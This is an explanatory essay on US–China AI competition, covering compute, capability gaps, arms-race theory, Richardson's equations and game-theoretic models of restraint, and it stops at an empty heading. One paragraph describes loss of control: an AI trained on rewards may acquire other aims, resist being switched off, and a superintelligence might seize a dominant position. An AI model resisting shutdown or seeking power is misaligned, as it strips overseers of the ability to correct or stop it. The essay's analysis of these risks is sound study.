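# Arms races in AI development and the concepts used to manage them

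## Who is competing, and what arms control offers

An AI race is a competition in which developers of advanced artificial intelligence want to be ahead of one another and speed up in response to one another. In late 2026 the developers that matter most are a handful of companies in the United States and China, and both governments treat the outcome as a question of national power. Officials and executives often describe the rivalry as a race, and sometimes as an arms race, though whether that label fits is a separate question. The comparison suggests managing the rivalry through arms control, a set of ideas that strategists developed during the Cold War to keep a rivalry between enemies from ending in catastrophe. How useful these ideas are for AI depends first on who is competing, for what, and how closely.

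### The competitors and their aims

Three American companies are in the lead: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes GPT; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. They sell access to "closed" models, which customers can use over the internet but cannot download. The three are very close in capability. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score of general capability, and on October 23 Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place at 169, with Google's newest model at 166. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, a record according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. An American lab that slows down has to worry about the other two at least as much as about China.

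The leading Chinese developers are Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). Most of them publish their models' weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up a model, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. In both the United States and China, companies rather than the government build the leading models. The US government controls the export of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and the Chinese government funds a domestic chip industry that could operate without these imports.

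It is not clear that the United States and China are pursuing the same goal. Kyle Chan, who testified to a US House committee in April, argues in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that raises output in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, rather than AI that matches people across the board. The national plans he cites are consistent with this, although DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about the larger goal. Published plans are also better evidence of what a government has declared than of what it would do if the larger goal came to look close.

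The most visible competition is for markets. Chinese labs charge little or nothing, and developers build on models they can download. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises Congress on China, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen on the main site for sharing models. The paper describes a loop in which adoption leads to improvements that attract more users. American firms still earn far more from their models. One investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expects downloadable models to eventually handle 95% of business queries, leaving the hardest 5% to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

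Military use is harder to separate out because the same model can be used for both civilian and military work. Chan notes that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for offence as well as defence. Hacking shows this overlap most clearly. Software makers often publish a security fix some time before it reaches users. Epoch AI's researchers gave the published fixes for Firefox, a browser with over 200 million users, to GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that Z.ai had released to the public as an ordinary downloadable product. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model reverse-engineered the fixes into working attacks on six recent versions, at about $1,000 each and without human input.

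### Compute

AI development depends on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Training a larger model takes more compute, as does running more copies of a finished one. Anthropic's paper *2028* (2026) argues for keeping the United States ahead and calls access to chips the most important ingredient in AI development. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the United States staying ahead, but few specialists would dispute the claim about chips.

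The United States has far more AI computing power than China. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Dan Wang gives the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated from satellite images that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Spending is part of the reason for the gap. Chan contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone.

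The other part is American policy. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and Chinese factories have had to produce advanced chips on older equipment, with more waste and at higher cost. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce roughly 4% as much total compute as the American firm Nvidia. Chan thinks the controls have slowed China in the short run but may speed up its chip industry in the long run. Chinese-made chips took nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025; before 2023 Nvidia alone had held 90% or more. China also has abundant electricity. It added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American companies complain that they cannot get power connected fast enough.

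### How close the two sides are

Chinese models are months behind, rather than the years one might expect with a seventh or a ninth of the compute. The usual way to measure the gap is to take the best open-weight model (one whose weights are public), which in 2026 has generally been Chinese, and find how long ago a closed model first matched it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trailed the leading model on December 3, 2026. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index built for comparisons over time, against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before, so Kimi was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, from Amazon, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a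 day every day until the next Chinese release.

The gap between open and closed models is larger when measured by hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart give the underlying scores. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between an OpenAI model from March (157) and one from April (162), while the leading models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

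Whether the gap is narrowing is less clear than headlines suggest. According to Rogelberg's (2026) summary in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, a Stanford report in April 2026 found China close to catching up. The British government's AI Security Institute also found a narrowing gap, though only in hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On general capability, the estimates in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Using a different index can also change the result. When Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale in October, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted a rating that placed it second in the world, ahead of OpenAI's best model. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months.

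Public tests in late 2026 therefore suggest that Chinese labs trail American ones by three to seven months, though some serious observers estimate more. Raschka points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, and these figures would not include a secret lead. Chan attributes Chinese labs' ability to keep up to real engineering advances made under pressure of scarcity, along with chip smuggling, compute rented abroad and distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer that keeps up partly by distilling the leader's models can stay close behind without being able to overtake. Parrack argues that focusing on the gap in months is a mistake because the real American advantage is compute, which will matter more as AI systems take over more of the work.

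### Why being first might matter

Some people expect AI to develop in ways that could make a lead of a few months very valuable, though such a lead is worth little in most industries.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people. The combined forecast of 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that estimated timelines have shortened quickly since then, and that many experts now expect AGI within a decade.

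The argument for a prize starts from the fact that AI research is a cognitive task. AI systems that can do it well can help build better systems, which do the research better still. A fast version of this loop is commonly called an "intelligence explosion", the term Rendall and colleagues use. They cite the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up without agreeing to slow down. At ten times the normal rate, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress, and a six-month lead would equal five. The leader could also run very large numbers of its systems. Parrack's point about compute matters here because more chips mean more artificial researchers, and more artificial workers for the economy and possibly the armed forces.

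A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Such a lead is very hard to gain over a nuclear power, because a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is hard to dominate. Some analysts therefore worry about AI that could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that such schemes would work, because countermeasures could defeat them even if a superintelligence devised them. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before its owner could exploit it. New ideas also have to pass through procurement and factories, which do not speed up tenfold just because research does. A decisive advantage is still possible, but the case for it assumes that the loop runs fast and that the physical world keeps pace, and the second assumption looks weaker.

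A government that wins the race may also lose control of the AI it has built. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Developers train AI systems by rewarding good results, which does not guarantee that a system ends up with the aims they intended. A system with other aims would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. This would be a nuisance with a weak system, but Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence outside human control might itself gain the dominant position that the racing governments wanted.

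The language of racing entered government documents well before anyone had settled these questions. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2021 a US national commission on AI urged Congress to organise the country to win a technological competition with China. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission went further in 2024, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). In January 2025 President Trump signed an order that made American "dominance" in AI official policy, and in July the White House released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, which it compares to the space race. It sets out measures to remove regulation, build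 data centres and power supply, and get allies to adopt American technology.

### What arms control offers

*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, defines arms control as all forms of military cooperation between potential enemies that aim to make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it comes, or reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it. This is broader than disarmament. It includes informal understandings and unspoken restraint as well as treaties, and it can even involve adding weapons that make a surprise attack less tempting. Potential enemies can cooperate in this way without trust or friendship, as long as there is some outcome they both want to avoid.

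For AI, the obvious outcomes that both sides want to avoid are a war that neither intended and a loss of control that would harm both. Chan, who takes a fairly hard line on competition with China, still proposes common safety protocols and channels of communication where the two countries' interests overlap. Schelling and Halperin's definition has to be broadened to cover these cases, because they were writing about governments and their armed forces, whereas private companies build the leading AI systems and loss of control is not a war.

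The Cuban missile crisis, a year after the book came out, shows the main tools in use. On October 14, 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Without those pictures, President Kennedy would have learned of the missiles only once they were ready to fire. Specialists use the term "monitoring" for collecting such information about a rival.

Kennedy then had to show what he intended. He chose a naval blockade over an air strike and announced it on television, which made it hard for him to back down but left the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, room to do so. In the same speech he threatened that the United States would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on itself and respond. Preventing an action by threatening to respond to it is called deterrence. Signalling continued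 after the danger had passed. Soviet crews taking the missiles home uncovered them on deck so that American aircraft could count them.

Communication was the hardest part. One of Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach Washington, and by the end of the crisis he was broadcasting his answer over Moscow radio to save time. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. American monitoring had also missed dozens of short-range nuclear warheads that Soviet forces had brought to Cuba along with the missiles in the photographs, and Washington did not learn of them until long afterwards. The Soviet forces could have used these warheads against the invasion that Kennedy's generals were recommending.

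## What makes a competition an arms race

A competition is an arms race if it meets four conditions: the parties are rivals, each is arming because of the other, the build-up is much faster than normal, and its purpose is military. Schelling and Halperin wrote about rivals arming against each other, and a build-up of this kind led to the missiles in Cuba. AI competition easily meets some of these conditions and barely meets others, and which ones it meets depends on whether one looks at armed forces or at the companies building the leading models.

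### The tests and the near misses

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, quantifies "unusually fast" with figures from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes as high as 20 to 25%. Wallace also required that the countries be roughly comparable in strength and that the pressure to arm come from their rivalry rather than from domestic politics. The source of that pressure is hard to check. Nioutsikos, writing about Greece and Turkey, treats motive as what turns a mutual build-up into an arms race, and blames the difficulty of measuring it for a stalemate in research on the two countries.

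A country that replaces its old tanks with better ones at the usual pace is modernising rather than racing, even if it has a particular enemy in mind. The race to the Moon was fast and reciprocal, but it ended when one side got there. Arms races have no such end point, as the historian Joseph Maiolo points out in a passage cited in Smith's *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020). The law sets the end of a patent race by giving the winner exclusive rights for a period of years, and the runner-up's work may be worth very little. In ordinary market competition, companies watch each other closely and spend heavily, but when a rival succeeds they lose customers rather than safety. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* places the AI rivalry closer to market competition, as a contest over platforms and innovation in which several parties can win.

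The distinctions matter because restraint has different effects in each case. Two navies that agree to build fewer battleships may both save money and stay as safe as before. An agreement between two companies to improve their products more slowly hurts their customers, and competition law usually forbids it. In a race with a finish line, a competitor who pauses may lose permanently.

### Richardson's equations

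Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race has two of them:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the amounts of arms held by two countries, and dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's arms are growing. The reaction, k, measures how strongly the first country responds to the other's arms. The restraint, a, measures how much its own arms slow further growth, because they are expensive and people tire of paying for them. The grievance, g, is the hostility or ambition that would lead it to arm even if neither side had any weapons. The letters l, b and h are the corresponding quantities for the second country.

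Suppose that on both sides the reaction is 0.5, the restraint is 1 and the grievance is 1. If both start with nothing, grievance alone makes each add arms at 1 unit a year. Once each has 1 unit, the rival's arms add 0.5 to the yearly growth rate, grievance adds 1, and restraint takes away 1, which leaves 0.5. At 2 units each, the rival's arms and grievance together add 2, restraint takes away 2, and growth stops. If a scare pushed both to 3 units, they would gradually fall back to 2.

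If the reaction rises to 1.2 and everything else stays the same, growth at 2 units each is 1.4 a year instead of zero, and at 10 units each it is 3 a year. Starting from nothing, each side has about 9 units after five years, 32 after ten and 268 after twenty. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, derives the general rule that arms settle at a steady level if a times b is greater than k times l, and have no stable level if it is smaller.

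That rule does not include grievance. If the two countries in the second example felt goodwill towards each other (a grievance of −1 instead of 1), they would still race if both started at the same level above 5 units, though they would disarm if both started at the same level below it. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness, which in his model means that they mistake a high k for a high g.

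Richardson tried the model on the years before the First World War. Military spending by France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increases were roughly 3%, 5%, 11% and 21%, so the last two pass Wallace's threshold, at least before adjusting for inflation. Richardson plotted the growth of the total against its size. The four points fell very close to a straight line, with reaction exceeding restraint by 0.73 a year, but four points are too few to test the model well.

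Smith finds only limited evidence that equations of this type describe military spending in a stable way. India and Pakistan looked like a good case from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Spending can also grow exponentially in two countries that are ignoring each other, because of their own arms industries or a common enemy, and the totals would look the same as in an arms race. Richardson claimed only that the equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think".

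### What the terms would mean for AI

For AI developers, x and y could stand for compute, or for spending on the most capable models. Reaction would be how much a developer speeds up when a competitor advances. For example, after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*). Restraint would be the cost of chips and electricity, the limits of investors' patience, and any regulation or safety work that slows growth. Grievance would be whatever drives a lab even without competitors, such as profit or scientific ambition, which is more like appetite than hostility.

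The fit to AI is poor in several places, and worst for the restraint term. A better AI model, unlike a battleship, attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for the next one. As long as this continues, restraint may be close to zero or even negative, and negative restraint makes spending grow without limit even when the reaction term is zero. Rapid growth in AI investment is therefore not proof of a race.

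Richardson's model also has no term for learning. A rival's new warship frightened a country but did not automatically make it better at building warships. AI labs can copy each other's advances, so one lab's progress may follow another's even if fear plays no part. In the data, this would look just like a strong reaction.

The number of competitors also matters. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when each pair would be stable. If each competitor has a restraint of 1 and a reaction of 0.6 to each rival, two competitors stabilize but three do not, because each one's total reaction to its two rivals is 1.2, which exceeds its restraint. Three American companies share the lead in AI, with several Chinese ones close behind, so a model of "the United States against China" could leave out much of the competitive pressure.

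Finally, AI developers want to be ahead, which suggests that they respond to how far ahead or behind they are rather than to how advanced their rivals are. Richardson worked out a version of his model with this assumption. In that version, arms levels always settle because a side that is ahead eases off. He considered it inadequate because arms races do happen. It seems inadequate for AI too, since a company hoping for a decisive advantage would have no reason to ease off as its lead grew.

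### Whether arms races lead to war

Richardson thought runaway arming could end in war, though Smith observes that in principle it could also end in bankruptcy. Researchers can test the link to war by counting how many past disputes turned into wars, with and without an arms race beforehand.

*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) gave the first well-known count of how often serious disputes between major powers became wars, with and without a preceding arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82%) became wars, compared with 3 of the 71 (4%) without one.

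Paul Diehl, another political scientist, could not reproduce Wallace's result. He objected that Wallace's index could indicate an arms race even when only one side was arming, and that most of the supporting cases came from the two world wars, which Wallace had split into many separate pairs of countries. In Diehl's count, published in 1983, 3 of 13 disputes preceded by an arms race led to war (23%), compared with 9 of the 73 other disputes (12%). With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

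Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, retested the argument using several measures of arms races and several lists of disputes. The link between arms races and escalation to war was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and removing the disputed world-war pairs made little difference. In one comparison using Diehl's measure, 14 of 53 disputes preceded by an arms race became wars (26%), compared with 17 of 204 without one (8%). Wallace was therefore right that disputes preceded by arms races are more likely to become wars, but he greatly overestimated the difference.

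All of these counts begin with disputes, so they miss any arms race that frightened both sides into leaving each other alone. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) avoided this problem by first identifying arms races between established rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. Their list has 71 arms races, according to peacesciencer's *Conventional Arms Races During Periods of Rivalry*, a dataset that reproduces it. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, and saw no sign of the deterrent effect that advocates of "peace through strength" would expect.

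Arms races still may not cause wars. Countries that hate each other tend to arm and to fight, so hatred could explain both. Gibler and colleagues partly address this by comparing rivals only with other rivals, and by modelling the start of disputes separately from their escalation. But rivals that race may already be more hostile than rivals that do not, and hostility is hard to measure. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, had already asked for tests that could tell whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. The association is probably real, but how much of it is causal remains open.

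Calling AI competition an arms race would therefore do little to predict whether it will lead to war. In Sample's comparison, nearly three-quarters of the disputes preceded by an arms race ended without war, and more than half of the wars were not preceded by one. These studies also measured the arming of states, so they offer no direct evidence about a boom in commercial data centres.

### Military AI

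Scharre, who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accepts that the United States and China are rivals of comparable strength whose military plans depend on each other, but argues that military spending on AI is too small for their competition to count as an arms race. One estimate put American military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in the 2020 budget year, about 0.7% of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. Scharre adds that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that counting private investment would not strengthen the case for an arms race because most of it is unrelated to weapons. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the armed forces that learn to use the technology well.

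Although AI is a small share of the Pentagon's budget, the request for it rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is growth of 31% a year, three times the threshold in Wallace's test. Wallace measured whole military budgets, which such a small item hardly affects. But people also speak of races in one kind of weapon, as with British and German battleships before 1914, and the relevant measure for those is growth in that one category. The budget probably also understates the build-up, since armed forces can buy models that companies developed with their own money. The American figures alone cannot show reciprocity, which would require comparable Chinese figures and some evidence that each country's spending responds to the other's.

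Evidence from battlefields points more clearly towards an arms race. Arbel and Tokson note that Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that arms-race dynamics are already observable in military AI. It describes wars as testing grounds from which new capabilities spread, partly because China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange knowledge. But Russia and Ukraine are at war, and countries at war arm quickly against each other. The spread of a capability is also weaker evidence of an arms race than a country's reaction to a rival, because an army may copy a useful drone without having any particular rival in mind.

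Scharre does allow for another kind of race, in speed. If one side's machines react faster than people can, the other side has to automate as well or lose engagements, even if the faster decisions are worse. This is a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Scharre compares it to the arms races biologists describe between predators and prey, in which both keep adapting and neither gains. A race in speed would not show up in budgets, because each side escalates by leaving more decisions to machines.

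Military AI is therefore closer to an arms race than its 1% share of the budget suggests. The rivalry and the military purpose are clear, and American spending on it has grown, from a low base, as fast as spending does in an arms race. The United States and China are probably each building up in response to the other, judging by how their officials talk, but nobody has measured this well.

### Frontier AI and the finish line

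The companies building the most capable models easily pass the speed test. Four American technology companies planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, which is close to the entire US defence budget of 2020. The companies building these models also react to each other, often within months. But they fail the test of military purpose. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, points out that the leading firms are not building weapons and measure success in revenue and market share. Commercial products such as chatbot subscriptions are not armaments, even though the firms' models can help with hacking and other military tasks, which gives governments a reason to care who leads.

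Reciprocity is also weaker between the two governments than between the companies. Harvard's D3 research institute, like Chan, sees the two countries as pursuing different goals. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that Washington is preparing for a short race to build AGI when it should prepare for a long race to adopt AI.

Even if frontier AI is not an arms race, the White House's comparison with the space race suggests that it might still be a race with a finish line. Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that it has none, because AI capabilities keep accumulating and there is no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon. A country could "win" in a lasting sense only by using a temporary lead to conquer or permanently disable its rival, which is a war aim and ought to be debated as one.

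They add that going faster also helps competitors, because knowledge about AI spreads. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the method secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Knowledge also spreads through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has reported distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies involving more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

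Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, because making these takes huge factories and know-how that nobody can write down. They think AI is different, and they are probably right about algorithms. But compute looks more like the exceptions, because it depends on those same chipmaking machines. Most of the leaks they describe also depend on the leader publishing its research or selling access to its models. A lab that kept its best system for internal use would prevent those leaks, but not theft or the movement of staff between companies.

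A lab would have good reason to do that if its AI were improving itself. Self-improvement is the best reply to Arbel and Tokson, because an intelligence explosion could turn a short lead into a large one before anyone could copy the leader. Arbel and Tokson answer that this requires exponential growth, whereas technologies usually run into diminishing returns, and each equal improvement in AI has taken a multiple of the compute used for the previous one. They also expect electricity and hardware to become the bottleneck, and a follower to catch up once its own systems start improving themselves.

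The first part of this answer is weaker than it looks, because progress can be very fast despite diminishing returns to research effort if the effort itself is multiplying, as it would with automated researchers. The last part is right if growth flattens out, since the follower then catches up. But if capability keeps doubling every month, a rival three months behind has an eighth of the leader's capability, and starting its own loop will keep it at an eighth. The physical bottlenecks are a better objection, although it is unclear which country they would favour, since China has more spare electricity and the United States has far more chips.

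Even an eightfold lead would be a finish line only if it gave its holder a decisive advantage, and nuclear weapons make that hard to achieve. The evidence as of 2026 suggests that frontier AI development is an AI race. Companies do most of it for commercial reasons, and being first has so far brought a lead of months. It would become an arms race if governments began building these systems mainly to use against each other. A finish line is also possible, and it would make restraint harder to arrange than in an ordinary arms race, because a party that mistakenly held back might never be able to catch up.

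## Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

A country that might never catch up has a reason not to hold back alone. The prospects for any agreement depend on whether it would hold back if it knew that its rival was doing the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard game for each answer. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would cheat even on a rival it trusted completely, while in a stag hunt, each side would keep an agreement as long as it expected the other to keep it.

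### The two games

Two mathematicians at RAND, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects in separate rooms. Whatever one suspect does, the other gets a shorter sentence by betraying him, so both talk and go to prison for longer than if both had stayed quiet.

Suppose each side in an AI race can either hold back or build. The first number in each cell of the table is side A's payoff, and a higher number means a better outcome.

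| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. A therefore builds either way, and so does B, and both get 1 when they could have had 3. A promise to hold back would change nothing, because each side would gain by breaking it.

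The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Changing the payoff for building alone from 5 to 2 turns the first table into a stag hunt.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by holding back if B holds back, but still does better by building if B builds. The game has two equilibria, because neither side can gain by changing only its own choice when both hold back or when both build. Both sides prefer that both hold back, but they can end up building if they doubt each other.

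In a third game, chicken, each side wants to build if the other holds back but would rather hold back alone than have both build. In a fourth, deadlock, both sides build and prefer that to both holding back, so they have nothing to negotiate about.

### The claim that AI is a prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control arrangement for superintelligence looked "extremely unstable" because a country could too easily break out of it. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, he argued, but for those who fear superintelligence, building it is the same as firing it. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence could work only if the chance of catastrophe were "well north of 50%".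 *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes both writers and disagrees with them.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) turned the claim into a formal model. Two countries each choose, once and at the same time, between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. One of them is certain to get AGI first. It receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger of misuse, loss of control or war.

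Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than the shared cost, c. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 (A), coming second is worth 20 (B), and a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a 30% chance of being first (x = 0.3). The gain is then 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is 20, each would rather keep to the baseline as long as the other does, and the game is a stag hunt.

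The RAND researchers' title therefore describes only half of their result. Root (2026) found a similar pattern in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for RAND. A single round between the United States and China is a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage, but adding the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

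People often call AI a prisoner's dilemma simply because companies and governments are visibly racing. Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, objects in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that people can race without a good reason. If chess champions play chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, their enthusiasm does not make it a chess tournament. Grace compares AI developers to cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies get one. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and the other cities' hurry is not evidence of which.

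Grace is right that behaviour does not show which game the players are in, since mutual building is an equilibrium in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. But the comparison to cities deciding whether to bring in a horse that may hold treasure or soldiers understates how hard it is to stay out. A rival that succeeds in building AI may use it to dominate everyone else, and a global catastrophe caused by AI would also harm those who did not build it. Whether to build depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much damage it would do.

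### The danger at which the game changes

The philosophy teacher's essay works this out with three quantities. Winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth W, and losing to a rival whose AI stays under control is worth −W. Catastrophe is worth −D to both sides, whoever causes it, and the chance that building ends in catastrophe is q. If nobody builds, the outcome is worth 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gains and losses cancel out and only the risk of catastrophe remains. The table shows the average outcome for one side.

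| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| **Build** | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

If the rival builds, building is better than holding back by (1 − q)W, so each side always responds to building by building. If the rival holds back, then building is worse than holding back whenever qD is greater than (1 − q)W, which is the same as

q > W/(W + D)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (D = 9W), the threshold is 10%. Suppose W is 10 and D is 90. At a danger of 5%, building alone is worth 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, which is better than restraint, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At a danger of 20%, it is worth 8 − 18 = −10, so the game is a stag hunt.

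The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose. A side that is sure its rival will hold back cannot lose, so it only has to compare the prize with the danger. Aschenbrenner and Ash both rely on the fear of being left behind, but this fear cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

The threshold depends heavily on the ratio of D to W, which nobody can measure. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, roughly where Ash put it. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats a ratio of nine, which gives a threshold of 10%, as conservative, because catastrophe here means that people permanently lose control of the future and probably die out. This seems fair for a country as a whole. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more, which is at or above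 that threshold. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero".

### How much assurance restraint needs

A stag hunt makes an agreement possible, but a side that holds back while its rival builds still gets the worst outcome in the table. Each side therefore needs assurance, meaning enough confidence that the other will hold back to make holding back worthwhile. The essay does not calculate how much confidence is enough, so the following worked example extends its model.

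Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. A side that holds back gets 0 with probability p, and −(1 − q)W − qD otherwise. A side that builds gets (1 − q)W − qD with probability p, and −qD otherwise. Holding back is at least as good when

p ≥ (1 − q)W/(qD)

With D = 9W, a danger of 11% is just enough to make the game a stag hunt, but a government would have to be about 90% confident that its rival was holding back before doing the same. The required confidence falls to 63% at a danger of 15%, 44% at 20%, and 11% at 50%.

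Higher perceived danger and better monitoring can therefore partly substitute for each other. A government that gives its rival a 60% chance of holding back would build if it put the danger at 11%. It would hold back if new evidence convinced it that the danger was 20%, or if inspections raised its confidence in its rival's restraint to 90%. But when the danger is below 10%, the required confidence exceeds 100%, so no amount of monitoring would be enough without penalties for cheating. And at any danger below 100%, a government that was sure its rival was building would build too. Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when restraint would benefit both sides, so monitoring has to provide the assurance that the other side is holding back.

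### Changing the assumptions

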